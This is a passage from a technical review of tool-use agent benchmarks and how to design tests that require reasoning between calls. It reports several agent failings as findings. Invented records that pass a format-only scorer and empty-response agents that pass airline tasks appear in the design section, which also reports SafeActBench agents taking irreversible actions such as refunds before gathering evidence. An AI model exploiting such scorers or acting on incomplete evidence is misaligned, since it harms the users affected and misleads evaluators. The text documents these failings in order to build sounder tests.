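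The guessing game shows how such help can produce saturation. In one condition, Pedrozo and colleagues gave the model an updated list of the cities still possible, so it no longer had to work out what each answer ruled out.

| Model | Games won without the list | Games won with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no written reasoning | 8% | 77% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 10% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on word games | 78% | 100% |
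| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning | 94% | 100% |

Scores ranged from 8% to 94% without the list, but five of the six models scored perfectly with it. The list also showed the models which 40 cities were in the game, so the gain doesn't come only from having the deductions done for them. The five perfect scorers still differed slightly in how many questions they asked, from an average of 7.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking to 9.6 for the fine-tuned Llama, but a benchmark that reported only wins would have ranked them equally.

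## Simulated-service benchmarks: dependent calls, failures, costs and lasting changes

Several benchmarks simulate services such as shops and travel agencies, whose tools can fail, change in price or make lasting changes. Each benchmark puts a different obstacle in the way of a model that collects every fact before it starts reasoning. Some of these obstacles create decision dependence. Others only lengthen the chain of calls or make the task hard in ways unrelated to reasoning between calls.

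### Finding a route through 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retailer with 327 tasks and 1,665 tools. The model starts without any tool descriptions. It has 100 turns in total, and on each turn it can search the catalogue, call a tool it has already found, or answer. It can search by the information it has, the information it needs, or both, and each search returns up to 30 tools.

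Only 185 of the tools are useful. Each of these has five similar tools, which are unreliable and identified as such in their descriptions, and three replacements that appear only when the researchers block the original.

In one task, an accounting team knows the ID of a delivery attempt and wants the account that paid for the purchase. One solution takes eight calls:

1. Use the delivery attempt to find the shipment.
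2. Use the shipment to find the order.
3. Use the order to find a return request.
4. Use the return request to find the internal review of the return.
5. Use the review to find the refund.
6. Use the refund to find the payment authorisation.
7. Use the authorisation to find the record of the payment attempt.
8. Use that record to find the account number.

The request mentions none of the intermediate records, and the route is indirect. In another task that starts from the same delivery attempt, a search for a tool that looks up a payment method directly from an order finds nothing.

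Every call needs an ID from an earlier one, so this is data dependence. A model that knew the tools could write all eight calls in advance, with placeholders for the IDs. It could also learn the tools first by searching. The retailer's records contain 56 kinds of information, and a search for one kind returns every useful tool that produces it, so at most 56 searches would reveal all 185 useful tools. The shortest solutions take between five and nine calls, so a model could find the tools, plan the calls, run them and answer in about 66 turns. It would have to learn the names of the 56 kinds from the tool descriptions while searching, but it could plan before seeing any returned values.

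Models still find this difficult:

| Model | Tasks solved | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 6.1% |

A call is invalid if it breaks the rules of the environment, for example by using a tool the model hasn't found yet. Over half of GPT-5.4-Mini's calls were invalid, so its score may reflect poor call-writing as much as poor planning.

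Qwen3-8B's score has a different explanation. The model can take a step when the request names its start and end, but it can't work out which steps to take. Liu and colleagues also gave it 185 tasks that each needed only one tool. It had to search for the tool, choose it from a list that included unreliable lookalikes, and call it. It solved 85.95% of these tasks with no invalid calls. At the same success rate per step, it would solve about 47% of five-step tasks and 26% of nine-step ones. It solved none, so small errors adding up over a chain can't explain the result.

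Stronger models had a related problem. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the model made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never recovered. Across the four models that the researchers examined, 78.0% of these unhelpful calls came after the model had already found a tool that would have helped, so the search was usually not the cause. This fits Cao and Liu's result on AutomationBench, where handing the planning decision to a weaker model hurt performance the most.

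### When a tool on the route fails

PlanBench-XL has a second mode in which the researchers remove some of the tools on the known routes, always leaving at least one route open. When a search would have returned a removed tool, the model sees three replacements instead:

- One looks identical to the original but returns an error message.
- Another looks identical but returns a wrong value without any warning. A tool for checking a refund might give the status as "tuna".
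- The third does a related but different job, as its description makes clear.

The first two create decision dependence, because the model can't tell that a tool is broken until it calls the tool, and it must then find another route. If the tool returns an error message, this decision needs little thought, since an ordinary program could detect the error and try the next route on a list. A wrong value is harder for a program to handle, because it would have to detect that "tuna" isn't a refund status.

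GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% with no blocking to around 30% when the researchers left about one route open, and to 11.4% when the one remaining route was the longest. Liu and colleagues tested four models on each kind of failure separately, and silent failures harmed all four the most. After a silent failure, the models used the false value as an input to a later call 42.2% of the time. They never used an error message as an input, although they sometimes kept searching as if the call had worked.

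Giving models more attempts didn't help much. When a model was about to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it that the answer seemed incorrect and to keep exploring. Even with up to five such messages per task, most models gained less than five percentage points.

### Prices that change on the way

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian, Su et al., 2025) assigns a price to every call. Its travel tasks, such as choosing a hotel or a restaurant, follow a fixed series of steps: identify the user's preferences, search for candidates, filter them and choose one. Some tools perform a single step, while others perform several consecutive steps for roughly the sum of the individual prices. The model has to complete the task as cheaply as possible.

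Suppose a task has steps A, B and C, which cost 20, 18 and 22. A tool for A and B together costs 41, and a tool for B and C together costs 36. There are three routes:

| Route | Total cost |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 60 |
| A and B together, then C | 63 |
| A, then B and C together | 56 |

In the benchmark's static mode, the model sees the full price list before its first call and the prices never change, so it can choose the whole route in advance. The difficulty is the arithmetic of comparing routes, because the number of routes grows quickly with the number of steps. If there is a tool for every run of consecutive steps except the complete task, a five-step task has 15 routes and an eight-step task has 127.

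In the dynamic mode, prices can change during the task. If the price of doing B and C together rose to 45 after the model had paid for A, it would be cheaper to do them separately for 40. A model that stuck to its original plan would overpay by 5. This is decision dependence, because the best next call depends on prices that the model sees only after it has started. But a short program could always make the right choice by recalculating the cheapest remaining route after every call.

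The table gives results for the static mode. A model finds the cheapest route only if its calls match the best sequence exactly.

| Model | Five steps: correct answer | Five steps: cheapest route | Eight steps: cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 6.3% |
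| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | not reported |

A benchmark that scored only the answers would put GPT-4o within two points of GPT-5, but scoring the cost of the route separates them by 82 points. The two scores also measure different things, since in at least 3.4% of five-step tasks GPT-5 took exactly the right route and still gave the wrong answer.

Liu, Qian, Su and colleagues tested a greedy rule that picks the tool with the lowest average cost at each step. It found the cheapest five-step route only 10.8% of the time, but overspent by an average of 0.27. Single steps cost between 15 and 25, so the overspend is about 0.3% of the route's total cost if both figures use the same units. Exact-match scoring counts such near misses as complete failures.

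When prices changed during the task, GPT-5's exact-match rate fell by about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 34.9% of the time. Banning a tool lowered the two models' rates by only roughly 5 to 10 points, even though a ban altered the best route more than a price change did. The model receives a message when a tool is banned but must detect a price change without one.

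### Distracting and missing tools

Adding wrong tools alongside the right ones makes choosing a call harder, but it doesn't necessarily make the choice depend on earlier results, because a model can often reject a wrong tool from its description alone.

*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns written solutions to mathematics problems into 12,369 small calculation tools and uses them to test models on 7,699 questions. Each solution is a chain in which one tool's output becomes another's input. Models received the right tools alone, the right tools with distractors, or distractors alone. This table gives accuracy with five distractors and the share of questions on which the model called any tool when it had only the right ones.

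| Model | Right tools | Right tools and distractors | Distractors only | Used a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86.4% |

The main set is saturated for the three strongest models, and removing the right tools lowers their scores by less than one point. GPT-5 hardly used tools. Each question contains every fact the model needs, so a model that can do the mathematics can skip the calls. The problems also come from a public 2021 dataset, and strong models may have memorized some of them.

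The models did behave differently with the same tools. Claude 4.6 called a tool on 65.6% of questions when it had the right ones and on 15.2% when it had only distractors. With only distractors, Llama3-8B called a tool on 92.9% of questions and answered 8.7% of those correctly. Having the right tools mattered much more on a harder set of 329 questions that Choi and colleagues made with hand-written tools. A score of 99% on the main set is evidence of mathematical ability but provides almost no information about tool use.

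*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning without running the tools. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a complete plan. In another 900, it receives part of a trajectory, including tool results, and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model judges whether the plan or the actions are correct. Further tests add irrelevant tools, break a tool or make the task impossible.

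| Model | Complete plan | Next actions | Complete plan, without and with irrelevant tools | Next actions, without and with irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 77.3% / 55.4% | 85.3% / 78.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% / 69.9% | 80.0% / 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 79.3% / 67.0% | 86.7% / 85.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% | 30.7% / 29.7% | 74.0% / 75.5% |
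| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 26.7% / 21.4% | 73.3% / 69.6% |

Every model did better at choosing the next actions than at writing a complete plan. This does not necessarily contradict Otani and colleagues' finding that full-horizon planning was about as accurate as step-by-step planning, because the two scores here cover different amounts of work. A complete plan has to get every step right, while the next-action test asks for at most three actions. If a model chose each action correctly 77% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would choose five correct actions in a row only 27% of the time. GPT-5 scored 74.5% on complete plans, which is impressive by that standard.

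Irrelevant tools hurt the strong models' complete plans more than their next actions. A model has more chances to pick a wrong tool in a long plan, and it sees no results that could expose the mistake.

The broken-tool test comes closest to testing decision dependence. Sun and colleagues replaced a tool's result with an error and added a substitute tool. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases. The test covers only one decision, and the list of tools always included the right substitute.

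A missing tool is different because the model can notice that it is missing before making any calls. When the researchers removed a tool that a task required, GPT-5 declined the task 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 16% and Qwen3-VL-235B 7%. Removing a tool tests whether a model recognises an impossible task, and involves no reasoning between calls.

### Limits on calls and answers

A limit on calls is the most direct way to stop a model from looking up everything. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, combined such limits with many other rules. Their 200 test cases have an average of seven kinds of constraint each, out of 12:

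- **Resources:** the number of rounds, the total number of calls and the number of calls to particular tools.
- **Behaviour:** which calls must come before others or at the same time, and how many the model may make at once.
- **Tools:** which tools and inputs exist, which inputs are compulsory and what type each must be.
- **Response:** the length, format and content of the final answer.

A program checks every step and reports any violation to the model. The strict score counts a case only if the model answers every part correctly and never breaks a rule. The lenient score also counts cases in which the model broke a rule and then corrected itself. The table gives both scores for models with extended thinking turned on, and breaks down the strict score by two types of question.

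| Model | Strict, all cases | Lenient, all cases | Strict, one-step questions | Strict, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

No model reached 20% under strict scoring. The highest lenient score was 34.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking turned off.

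Reasoning between calls seems to account for little of this difficulty. GPT-5.2 failed three-quarters of the one-step questions, which have no chain of calls. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did better on chains than on one-step questions. Turning off extended thinking lowered GPT-5.2's strict score by only about two points and slightly raised Claude's, although a model can still write some reasoning between calls without it.

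Small lapses also add up under strict scoring. A model that kept each of seven independent rules 80% of the time would keep all seven only 21% of the time. The most common violations were exceeding the limit on total calls and leaving required content out of the final answer. Exceeding the limit is somewhat related to planning, but the omissions happen after the last call.

The call limits should be achievable, because Ye and colleagues based the constraints on a run that had reached the right answer and deliberately kept that run's trial and error. ZebraArena's tightest budgets, by contrast, might have been too small even for a perfect questioner. But keeping the trial and error may also leave room for a few unnecessary lookups, which would weaken the pressure to reason between calls.

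### Actions that can't be undone

When tools change state, a wrong call can also make the right one impossible. τ-bench's shop allows only one modification per pending order. Suppose a customer has ordered a lamp and a chair, and asks for the lamp in black. If the model changes the lamp immediately and the customer then asks for a smaller chair, the shop will refuse the second change. The order will have the wrong chair however well the model reasons from then on. A more careful model would have asked whether the customer wanted to change anything else before modifying the order.

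The scorer detects the mistake by comparing the final database with the one that the correct changes would have produced. The model fails the task if it misses a change or makes an extra one. Lookups don't change the database, so the model can make any number of them without penalty.

So state-changing tools don't by themselves stop a model from collecting all the facts first. In the shop, the model can look up every order and product before it changes anything, and doing so is good practice. But it can't look up what the customer wants, so it has to ask, and the reply can determine what to do next.

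Lasting changes mainly make errors harder to recover from. If a model gets each lookup right 99% of the time and can retry each failed lookup once, it will complete five lookups 99.95% of the time. If it gets each of five irreversible actions right 99% of the time, it will complete all five only 95.1% of the time. Scores will therefore be lower for the same amount of reasoning.

ToolSandbox simulates a phone on which one setting can affect another. To send a text message, for example, the model may first have to turn on the mobile connection, which may not work until it turns off low-battery mode. The model can discover these requirements from the error messages, which creates decision dependence. It can usually reverse a wrong setting. ToolSandbox also checks events during the task, giving partial credit for reaching required milestones and no credit if the model does something forbidden.

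Sun and colleagues tested three older models on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also act on the environment. The models either started work directly, wrote a plan first, or wrote a plan and revised it after Gemini 3 Pro critiqued it.

| Model | ToolSandbox: direct / plan / revised plan | τ²-bench: direct / plan / revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3 / 79.2 / 83.3 | 0.54 / 0.56 / 0.63 |
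| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 / 79.1 / 84.6 | 0.47 / 0.58 / 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 0.57 / 0.62 / 0.69 |

The ToolSandbox figures measure how closely a trajectory matches the expected one, so 85.5 doesn't mean the model completed 85.5% of the tasks. A revised plan helped in all six cases, while an unrevised plan helped in five, mostly only slightly. The models could still read results while carrying out their plans, so the gains don't show that advance planning can replace reasoning between calls.

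Newer models do much better on τ²-bench. *Agent-Reflex* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reach 98% on the benchmark's telecom tasks, so these tasks are close to saturation for strong models. Both models date from 2025, and the latest ones probably have even less room to improve. Evidently, a benchmark can saturate even when its tools change state.

But this saturation differs from the kind a retrieve-then-plan design can cause. Qwen3-8B scores only 18% on the same telecom tasks, so the tasks must require some ability that it lacks, and a score of 98% is evidence that the strong models have it. The score can't show whether that ability is reasoning between calls or something else, such as following a long policy.

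### Whether low scores mean poor reasoning

Models may also score low on these benchmarks because they lose track of a long conversation, misunderstand a vague request or are marked down by a strict grader.

Long context probably explains some failures on PlanBench-XL, where each search can add 30 tool descriptions. About 74% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs used a recently found tool, and when a better tool was available, the model had often found it much earlier. But forgetting doesn't explain all the failures. After a model had gone off track, a useful tool reappeared in its recent search results in 42.5% of cases, and the model still often ignored it.

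Some of the requests are also vague. One is for the "funding account reference", but the description of the tool that returns it refers to an account or card number. Vague wording can't easily explain why Qwen3-8B dropped from 86% on one-step tasks to zero on longer ones, though, since the same procedure generated both sets of requests.

The grader's strictness is harder to dismiss. In one PlanBench-XL run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the expected payment method ID, "pm_9001", but the grader marked it wrong because the model had looked up the customer's default payment method instead of the one used for the purchase. The two happened to be the same, but a customer can pay with another card, so the grader was right to reject the reasoning. In a different run, GPT-5.4 obtained the same ID in the same way and tried to use it in another tool. The environment repeatedly rejected its calls, and the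 run ended without an answer. A real service would probably have accepted the ID. Liu and colleagues present these runs as examples, which don't show how common such cases are.

Formatting rules can have a similar effect. A model failed one AgentFloor task because it gave its answer as text instead of submitting it.

Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative than its absolute scores because the request and the grader stay the same. On PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 fell from 51.9% to 11.4% when only the available tools changed, so wording or grading alone can't explain the drop. The longer detours also lengthened the conversations, and the added context may account for part of the drop.

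CostBench offers a cleaner comparison than CCTU. A price change leaves the task, the number of steps and the scoring rule unchanged, yet it lowered GPT-5's exact-match rate by about 20 points. The exact-match rule is equally strict in both conditions, so it can't easily explain the difference. CCTU's main results don't include a run of the same questions without the constraints, so readers can't separate the effect of the constraints from the difficulty of the questions.

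## Designing and checking a benchmark that requires reasoning between calls

A designer can start by listing the decisions the benchmark should measure, such as which tool to call after an unexpected result. The model itself must then make those decisions. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, make this a condition for treating a score as evidence about a model, because the software around a model often retries failed calls or fetches further pages of results automatically.

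The decisions a model makes between calls also have to affect its score. In one experiment, models could retry a failed request or skip it. No model skipped a request in any of 120 runs, so the choice couldn't separate good models from bad ones.

### Five checks before release

Running the same tasks under five altered conditions shows which parts of the work they require.

| Check | What a high score shows |
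|---|---|
| Put all the tool results in the prompt and remove the tools | The residual problem is easy |
| Make the calls with a fixed script, then let the model answer | Nobody has to decide which calls to make |
| Let the model plan every call in advance, with placeholders | The model can choose its calls without reading any results |
| Switch off the model's written reasoning | The model can manage without writing its reasoning down |
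| Change one tool result and look at the next call | The model uses the result to choose the call |

A benchmark that isolates reasoning between calls should produce high scores on the first check and low scores on the second and third, and a sound step-by-step method should still succeed.

When a benchmark supplies tool results in the prompt, it should include the irrelevant results that a model would normally collect, because surplus text can lower accuracy. *From Evidence to Action* makes a related comparison using SafeActBench, the set of 656 cases it introduces about actions such as refunds. Three systems judged a proposed action correctly at least 95% of the time, but on the same cases they succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act for themselves. Not all of that gap comes from reasoning between calls, since a single wrong input also fails a case.

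Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran a fixed script with no language model on ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which a model collects trade records from an unreliable service and removes duplicates. The script scored 96.8, while Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. The surrounding software handled most of the task. The scorer checked the format of the records but not their values, so a set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

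The researchers then had the models make the decisions and compared the records they submitted with the true ones. Eight models now had average scores ranging from 0 to 0.974. The two that scored 0 never submitted a valid set of records, so the new scores also depend on whether a model can write out a long table.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that the simplest script, an agent that returns empty responses, passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, the user requests something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts an unchanged database as success.

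Checking whether a model can succeed with a plan made in advance requires two versions of the test. In one, the model sees no results until all its calls are complete. In the other, it sees a call's result only when that call fails, as in Otani and colleagues' experiment. If the model scores high only in the second version, it needs to read error messages but not successful results.

A high score without written reasoning is hard to interpret, because the model may still reason internally or reconstruct the missing reasoning. Swapping the reasoning is more informative than removing it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a log file is locked, and gives the model the reasoning written for the other version. The swap changed which files the model moved. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing whether the file was locked altered the decision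 in at most two of more than 100 pairs for each of two small models. Written reasoning guided these models' actions, although larger models may behave differently.

A benchmark can test reasoning between calls by changing one tool result and checking whether the model's next call changes as it should. The designer should write down the expected change before running any model, and include edits that shouldn't affect the next call. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* specifies the expected changes in advance for edited patient records. GPT-5 ranked first of six models on an ordinary score for treatment recommendations but fourth on how well its recommendations responded to the edits. With only six models, the difference in rankings could be due to chance.

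The edits also have to make sense. Medical reviewers flagged 37 of 100 sampled cases as incoherent, and a model may be right to ignore an incoherent edit. If a designer deletes an operation from one part of a patient's record, the rest of the record shouldn't still mention it.

The same check can involve removing a result. In SafeActBench, three systems still took the action in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs after the researchers withheld a record essential to the decision.

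### Adaptive gain

The checks on fixed calls lead to a simple measure of how much a model benefits from choosing its calls as it goes:

adaptive gain = S(step by step) − max S(fixed in advance)

Adaptive gain is the model's score when it sees each result before its next call, minus the best score of any method that fixes its calls in advance, under the same limits and scoring rule. The adaptivity gap is instead a ratio, and it compares the best possible plans rather than measured scores.

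*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a puzzle to show how the gain depends on the number of calls allowed. The puzzle has two groups of three yes-or-no facts, and a hidden switch determines which group matters. The answer depends on whether that group contains an odd number of "yes" facts, but it is reversed in 10% of cases. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, abstaining earns nothing, and each question deducts 0.03.

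An adaptive plan asks about the switch, then about the three facts in the right group. Its expected score is

1 − 2(0.1) − 4(0.03) = 0.68

With a limit of four questions, the best fixed plan asks about one group and hopes that it is the right one. Its expected score is

0.5 − 0.1 − 3(0.03) = 0.31

The adaptive gain is therefore 0.37. With a limit of seven questions, a fixed plan could ask about everything and score 1 − 0.2 − 0.21 = 0.59, which would reduce the gain to 0.09.

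The measure has several limits:

- It is too high if the designer overlooks a good fixed method. The comparison should include several, among them a short program with "if" rules. If the program does as well as the model, the task requires feedback between calls but not much reasoning.
- A low gain can mean that the task doesn't need reasoning between calls or that the model is bad at it. A hand-written solver that is known to use the results well can settle which.
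- A low gain doesn't mean that the task is easy to plan. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) describes a planner that can revise its plan after every observation and still fails, because the action it needs becomes available only after a chain of preparatory steps.

### Design changes and their side effects

Five changes can make it harder to collect everything first, but each can lower scores for reasons unrelated to reasoning between calls.

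| Change | Unwanted effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision dependence | The text becomes longer or harder to understand | Add a matched version in which the next call is always the same |
| Limited calls | A typing error can use up a call the model needs | Leave a spare call, and test simple rules under the same limit |
| State-changing tools | A lucky action passes, and a small slip can ruin the task | Check what the model knew before it acted |
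| Silent failures | The model may have no way to detect the error | Provide a second source, and include tasks without errors |
| Unsolvable cases | A model that does nothing passes | Require an investigation before the model stops |

Decision dependence works best with a limit on calls. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) analyses a search in which records lead along one of many possible paths to the needed fact. Given the same number of reads as a method that follows the records, a method that chooses all its reads in advance recovers a share of the needed information that approaches zero as the number of paths grows. But if each record names the next one, the task has only data dependence, so the designer still needs to test how well advance planning does on it.

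Even realistic-looking limits can produce misleading results. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave three models a quota of requests and tightened it partway through some runs. All three did worse in those runs, but a program that always retried failed requests lost 0.096, more than any of the models. The tighter quota alone could therefore explain the drop, without any fault in the models' decisions.

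A model that uses state-changing tools can reach the right final state by luck. Suppose a customer has two charges for the same amount and asks for a refund of the second. A model that checks only the first charge may still make the correct refund. SafeActBench therefore records which facts a model has established about which charge before it acts. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the single-action runs where a model attempted an action, it acted before it had all the evidence. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten systems succeeded at least 93% of the time.

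A fair test of silent failures changes only what the tool returns, as *Don't Blindly Trust It* does. The test also needs tasks where the tool returns correct results, because a model that rejects every tool result would otherwise look careful.

SafeActBench addresses the do-nothing problem by testing for "investigated non-action". In 175 cases, the right outcome is to change nothing, but the model passes only if it first looks up the facts that rule the action out. Depending on the system, 21.7% to 62.9% of runs stopped too early, and a scorer that checked only the database would have passed them.

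A benchmark can also hide information about its tools. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) removes names and descriptions, so a model has to learn what each tool does by using it. In one version, the model plays chess with undocumented tools that specialise in different stages of the game. Earlier results then influence later calls, but a model that would choose well between familiar tools may still score low because it never learned what these ones do.

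### Redesigning the trip with nine lookups

The original Vienna trip has three cities and a limit on the hotel price. A reliable model scores about 98% on it by first collecting all nine prices.

**Step 1 is to add more cities.** There are now eight cities, each with one hotel, and the request states that exactly one hotel is within the price limit. The model must name the city and give the total price of the trip. There are 24 facts to collect, but adding cities alone changes very little because a model with unlimited calls can still look up everything.

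**Step 2 is to limit the calls.** A careful model can look up all eight hotels, find the affordable one and then look up the two fares for its city, which takes ten calls. A limit of 11 leaves one spare for a mistake. A fixed list of 11 calls can cover all three facts for only three cities, so it has a 3/8 chance of including the right city. A twelfth call would raise this to 4/8.

**Step 3 adds results that a simple program can't interpret.** A short program can still solve the second version by checking each hotel against the price limit, so each hotel record now contains a note. In half the tasks, the affordable hotel's note changes the outbound flight. For example, the hotel in Porto might tell guests that the local airport is closed on the arrival date and that they should fly to Vigo and take a free bus. In the other half, the note is irrelevant. It might mention that the owner has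 another hotel in Vigo. There are 20 possible replacement airports, too many to look up within the call limit.

The table shows the scores of methods that make no mistakes. The program looks up the hotels, then the flights for any hotel within the price limit, and ignores the notes.

| Version | Best fixed list of calls | Simple program | Model that reads each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cities, no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
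| Eight cities, no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight cities, 11 calls | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight cities, 11 calls, notes | about 19% | 50% | 100% |

The adaptive gain is zero in the first two versions. In the third, it is 62.5 points against a fixed list but still zero against the program, so the task needs feedback but no real judgement. In the last version, the program scores 50 points lower than a model that reads the results.

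At the error rates assumed for the original task, a model that makes ten calls and interprets every note correctly would still score about 98%. If it misinterpreted one in ten of the notes that matter, it would lose about five points. A model that ignored the notes would score about 49%.

The notes also test reading comprehension, which the first check can measure. If a model gets the total wrong even with all the hotel records and fares in the prompt, its choice of calls did not cause the error. The designer should hide the notes from anyone writing a program to solve the task, who could otherwise add a rule for each note.

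Even the last version requires the model to read results only once before choosing its next calls. It can look up all the hotels in one turn, read the results and look up both flights in the next. To test a longer chain of decisions, the designer could add a note to the flight record that changes which return flight to look up.

### Valid tasks and useful items

Zhu and colleagues divide validity into two parts. Task validity means that a model can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes a run if and only if the model solved the task. They assessed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with each kind of validity in seven. They recommend using an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. In the trip example, the solver would also confirm that 11 calls are enough.

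For tasks without such a solver, Keren and colleagues give a model the calls from the reference solution as hints, shuffled and with some of the inputs hidden. The model then has to reach the right final state with the help of a simulated customer. Success is good evidence that the task is possible, though the model might also have exploited a flaw in the task.

Automated audits can catch further errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) audits 168 benchmarks using an agent that can inspect files and run code. The agent checks for problems such as contradictory answers and leaks from the testing software.

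A valid item is useless for comparing models if they all solve it. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such items from existing sets of mathematics and factual questions. They ran the small model Qwen3-4B without tools and kept the 500 questions in each set on which it scored lowest. This cut the model's running time on HotpotQA from about two hours to eight minutes.

The filter was less successful at keeping difficult questions. The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores without tools.

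| Question set | Questions before filtering | Score on all questions | Score on the 500 kept | Score on those 500 in the main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.896 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.226 |
| SQuAD v2 | 11,873 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.702 |

The filter was meant to keep the questions the model found hardest, but on GSM8K and SQuAD the model did better on those questions in the main evaluation than it had on the full sets during filtering. The main evaluation used different settings and a language-model judge, while the filter scored factual answers by their overlap with a reference. The filter probably marked many correct answers wrong and so kept questions that the model could answer. With tools, seven of the eight models still scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on the filtered GSM8K questions.

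Qwen3-4B may fail a question without tools only because it lacks a fact that one search would provide, so its failure doesn't show that the question requires reasoning between calls. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, tools raised accuracy by 26 points on average with about one call per question.

A better filter for this purpose would keep tasks that a step-by-step solver completes and a fixed plan doesn't. The designer should confirm the selection with fresh runs and the final scoring method, and should filter with models that won't appear in the results. Otherwise, the selection will be biased against the models used to make it.

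### What to report

Three scores can show where a model is weak: how often it gathers all the facts it needs, how often it solves the residual problem when given those facts in the prompt, and how often it makes a good next call at a decision point. Suppose two models both score 70% on the final version of the trip. The first has a problem with reasoning between calls, because it always calculates the total correctly but chooses the right flight in only 40% of the tasks where the note matters. The second doesn't have this problem, since it always chooses the right flight, but it gets 30% of the totals wrong.

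A researcher can score the next call by saving the state of a run at a decision point and trying each option from there. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) does this and records whether each option leads to success, what it costs and whether it causes a serious error. This method allows more than one option to count as good, but each option's result also depends on how well the model completes the rest of the run.

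Some calls deserve credit even though they don't immediately narrow down the answer. In Sengupta's puzzle, the best first question is about the state of the switch, which by itself gives no information about the answer.

A benchmark that scores the number of calls needs to justify the baseline it compares them with. In the redesigned trip, a model that checks hotels one at a time finds the affordable one after 4.5 lookups on average, and two fare lookups bring the average total to 6.5 calls. A model that checks all the hotels at once makes ten calls in total, or 54% more, but may finish sooner because it needs fewer turns.

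Averages can also exclude most of the data. TIDE-Bench calculates efficiency by dividing each answer's quality by its number of calls, and leaves out questions with no calls. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.012 calls per question over six sets of 500 questions, so its efficiency score is based on at most about 36 of the 3,000 questions.

When scores are near the ceiling, readers need to see their spread as well as the average. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the spread among the top models, and deciding in advance when to revise or retire the benchmark. In the repaired version of ComtradeBench, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's scored 0.787. The worst result tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so the average of the worst fifth of runs is a steadier measure. It was 0.720 for GPT-5 and 0.799 for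 Haiku.

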